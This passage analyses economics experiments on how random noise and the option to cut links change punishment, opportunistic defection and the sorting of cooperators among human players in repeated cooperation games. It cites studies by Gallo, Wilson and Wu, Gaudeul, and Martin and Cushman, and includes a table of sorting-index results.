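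People may also retaliate less because their partners can leave them. In the experiments in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, participants punished less and reciprocated more when they thought others could easily form new relationships. Given a choice, they stayed with partners who reciprocated and left those who punished them. In the Singapore experiment, a player who defected against everyone to punish one partner would lose links with cooperators much sooner in a fast group. The experiment cannot show whether players avoided defecting for this reason or because they preferred to cut links.

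In pairs, the value of leaving affects which punishment people choose. Wilson and Wu estimated the strategies of students whose joint projects could fail by bad luck. Where leaving paid less than a dollar a round, about 5% of strategies used it as a punishment, compared with 34% where it paid more. The option to leave also made players more patient with a partner who might only have been unlucky. Among students who could not leave, 10% of strategies were lenient, compared with 36% to 38% among those who could. Forgiving strategies were about equally common in both groups.

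The students in Jena studied by Gaudeul and colleagues left their partners for two reasons. When working alone paid little, they mostly left to punish a failure and meant to come back, but when it paid well, immediate gain mattered more. Neither experiment varied how often people could leave, so they provide evidence about the effect of an exit's value but not its frequency.

One might expect noise to affect cutting links more than defecting, because people seem to choose partners by their intentions. In Martin and Cushman's (2015) *To Punish or to Leave*, one student divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The fair die split the money evenly two thirds of the time, and the selfish die gave it all to the roller two thirds of the time. Before learning the result, the other student decided how to respond to each combination of die and outcome. Some could reduce or increase the roller's money,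 and others could keep the roller as a partner or switch to a new one.

Of the 31 players who could switch, 24 took account of the choice of die and only eight of the result. Of the 31 who could punish or reward, 14 took account of the choice and 14 of the result. Switching depended mainly on what the roller had intended, which players in Singapore could only guess from a record. Even so, noise weakened both kinds of punishment there. The two sets of estimates measure different things, so they do not show which kind it weakened more. Punishing was also free in the dice game, unlike defecting in a network.

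### Defecting after a good record

Noise also made players with good records defect more often. Gallo and colleagues counted how often people chose to defect after at least four cooperative actions in the last five rounds. Without noise, they did so 16% of the time in fast groups and 14% in slow ones. Noise raised these rates significantly, to 30% (p = 0.021) and 33% (p = 0.009). The researchers call this opportunistic play, because a player with a good record can defect and let others blame the computer.

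Some of the increase would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour, because noise lets a larger number of unreliable players get a good record by luck. Suppose half of all players mean to cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 40%. Those with good records would then defect 14% of the time without noise and 17% with it. This difference accounts for only a small part of the observed increase.

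It is less clear that players were hiding behind the noise. Across all players, the share who meant to defect rose by about 12 percentage points in fast groups and 16 in slow ones. It rose only slightly more among players with good records, by 14 and 19 points. Players with good records may have defected for the same reasons as everyone else, including retaliation against partners whose actions the computer had reversed. A player who defected once in five rounds still had a good record, and others rarely cut links to such players even without noise. Hiding would therefore have done little to protect their links, though it might have protected them from retaliation.

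Players with exactly four cooperative actions provide a clearer test, because their record already includes one defection that has to be excused. In the draft, Gallo and colleagues report a significant increase for these players only in fast groups.

### Why cooperators stopped finding one another

In experiments without noise, cooperators with changeable links usually end up linked to one another. To measure this sorting, Gallo and colleagues divided players by their first-round choice, which the later game could not influence. If *w* is the share of first-round cooperators in the group and *H* is the share of their links that go to one another, the sorting index is

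(*H* − *w*)/(1 − *w*).

The index is 1 if first-round cooperators link only to one another. The researchers treat 0 as no sorting, but that is slightly off in a group of 12 because players can't link to themselves. Each first-round cooperator has one fewer cooperator to link to than *w* implies, so random links give an index of −1/11, or about −0.09.

| | Slow, no noise | Slow, noise | Fast, no noise | Fast, noise |
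|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting index | 0.061 | −0.024 | 0.122 | −0.006 |
| Share of first-round cooperators' links that went to one another | 58% | 54% | 63% | 56% |
| Share expected by chance | 51% | 52% | 53% | 52% |

In fast groups, noise lowered the sorting index from 0.122 to −0.006 (p = 0.046), which by the researchers' standard means that sorting vanished. Measured from a baseline of −0.09, noise removed about 60% of the sorting. In slow groups the index fell from 0.061 to −0.024, which was not significant but was more than half of the sorting measured from the same baseline. The index fell by 0.04 more in fast groups than in slow groups, with a standard error of 0.08 if the published measures of spread are standard deviations between groups, as they seem to be. With noise, both kinds of group had about the same low level of sorting, whereas without it fast groups had more.

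The researchers attribute the loss to patience, because players who keep and accept defectors end up surrounded by them. Patience probably contributed, but players' own inconsistency was probably the larger obstacle. Five noisy actions would have been enough to separate constant cooperators from constant defectors almost completely, but even first-round cooperators often meant to defect. Without noise, they meant to cooperate 69% of the time in slow groups and 77% in fast ones. With noise, the rates were only 54% and 67%. A cooperator who cut every partner with a poor record would have dropped many people who had started out as cooperators.
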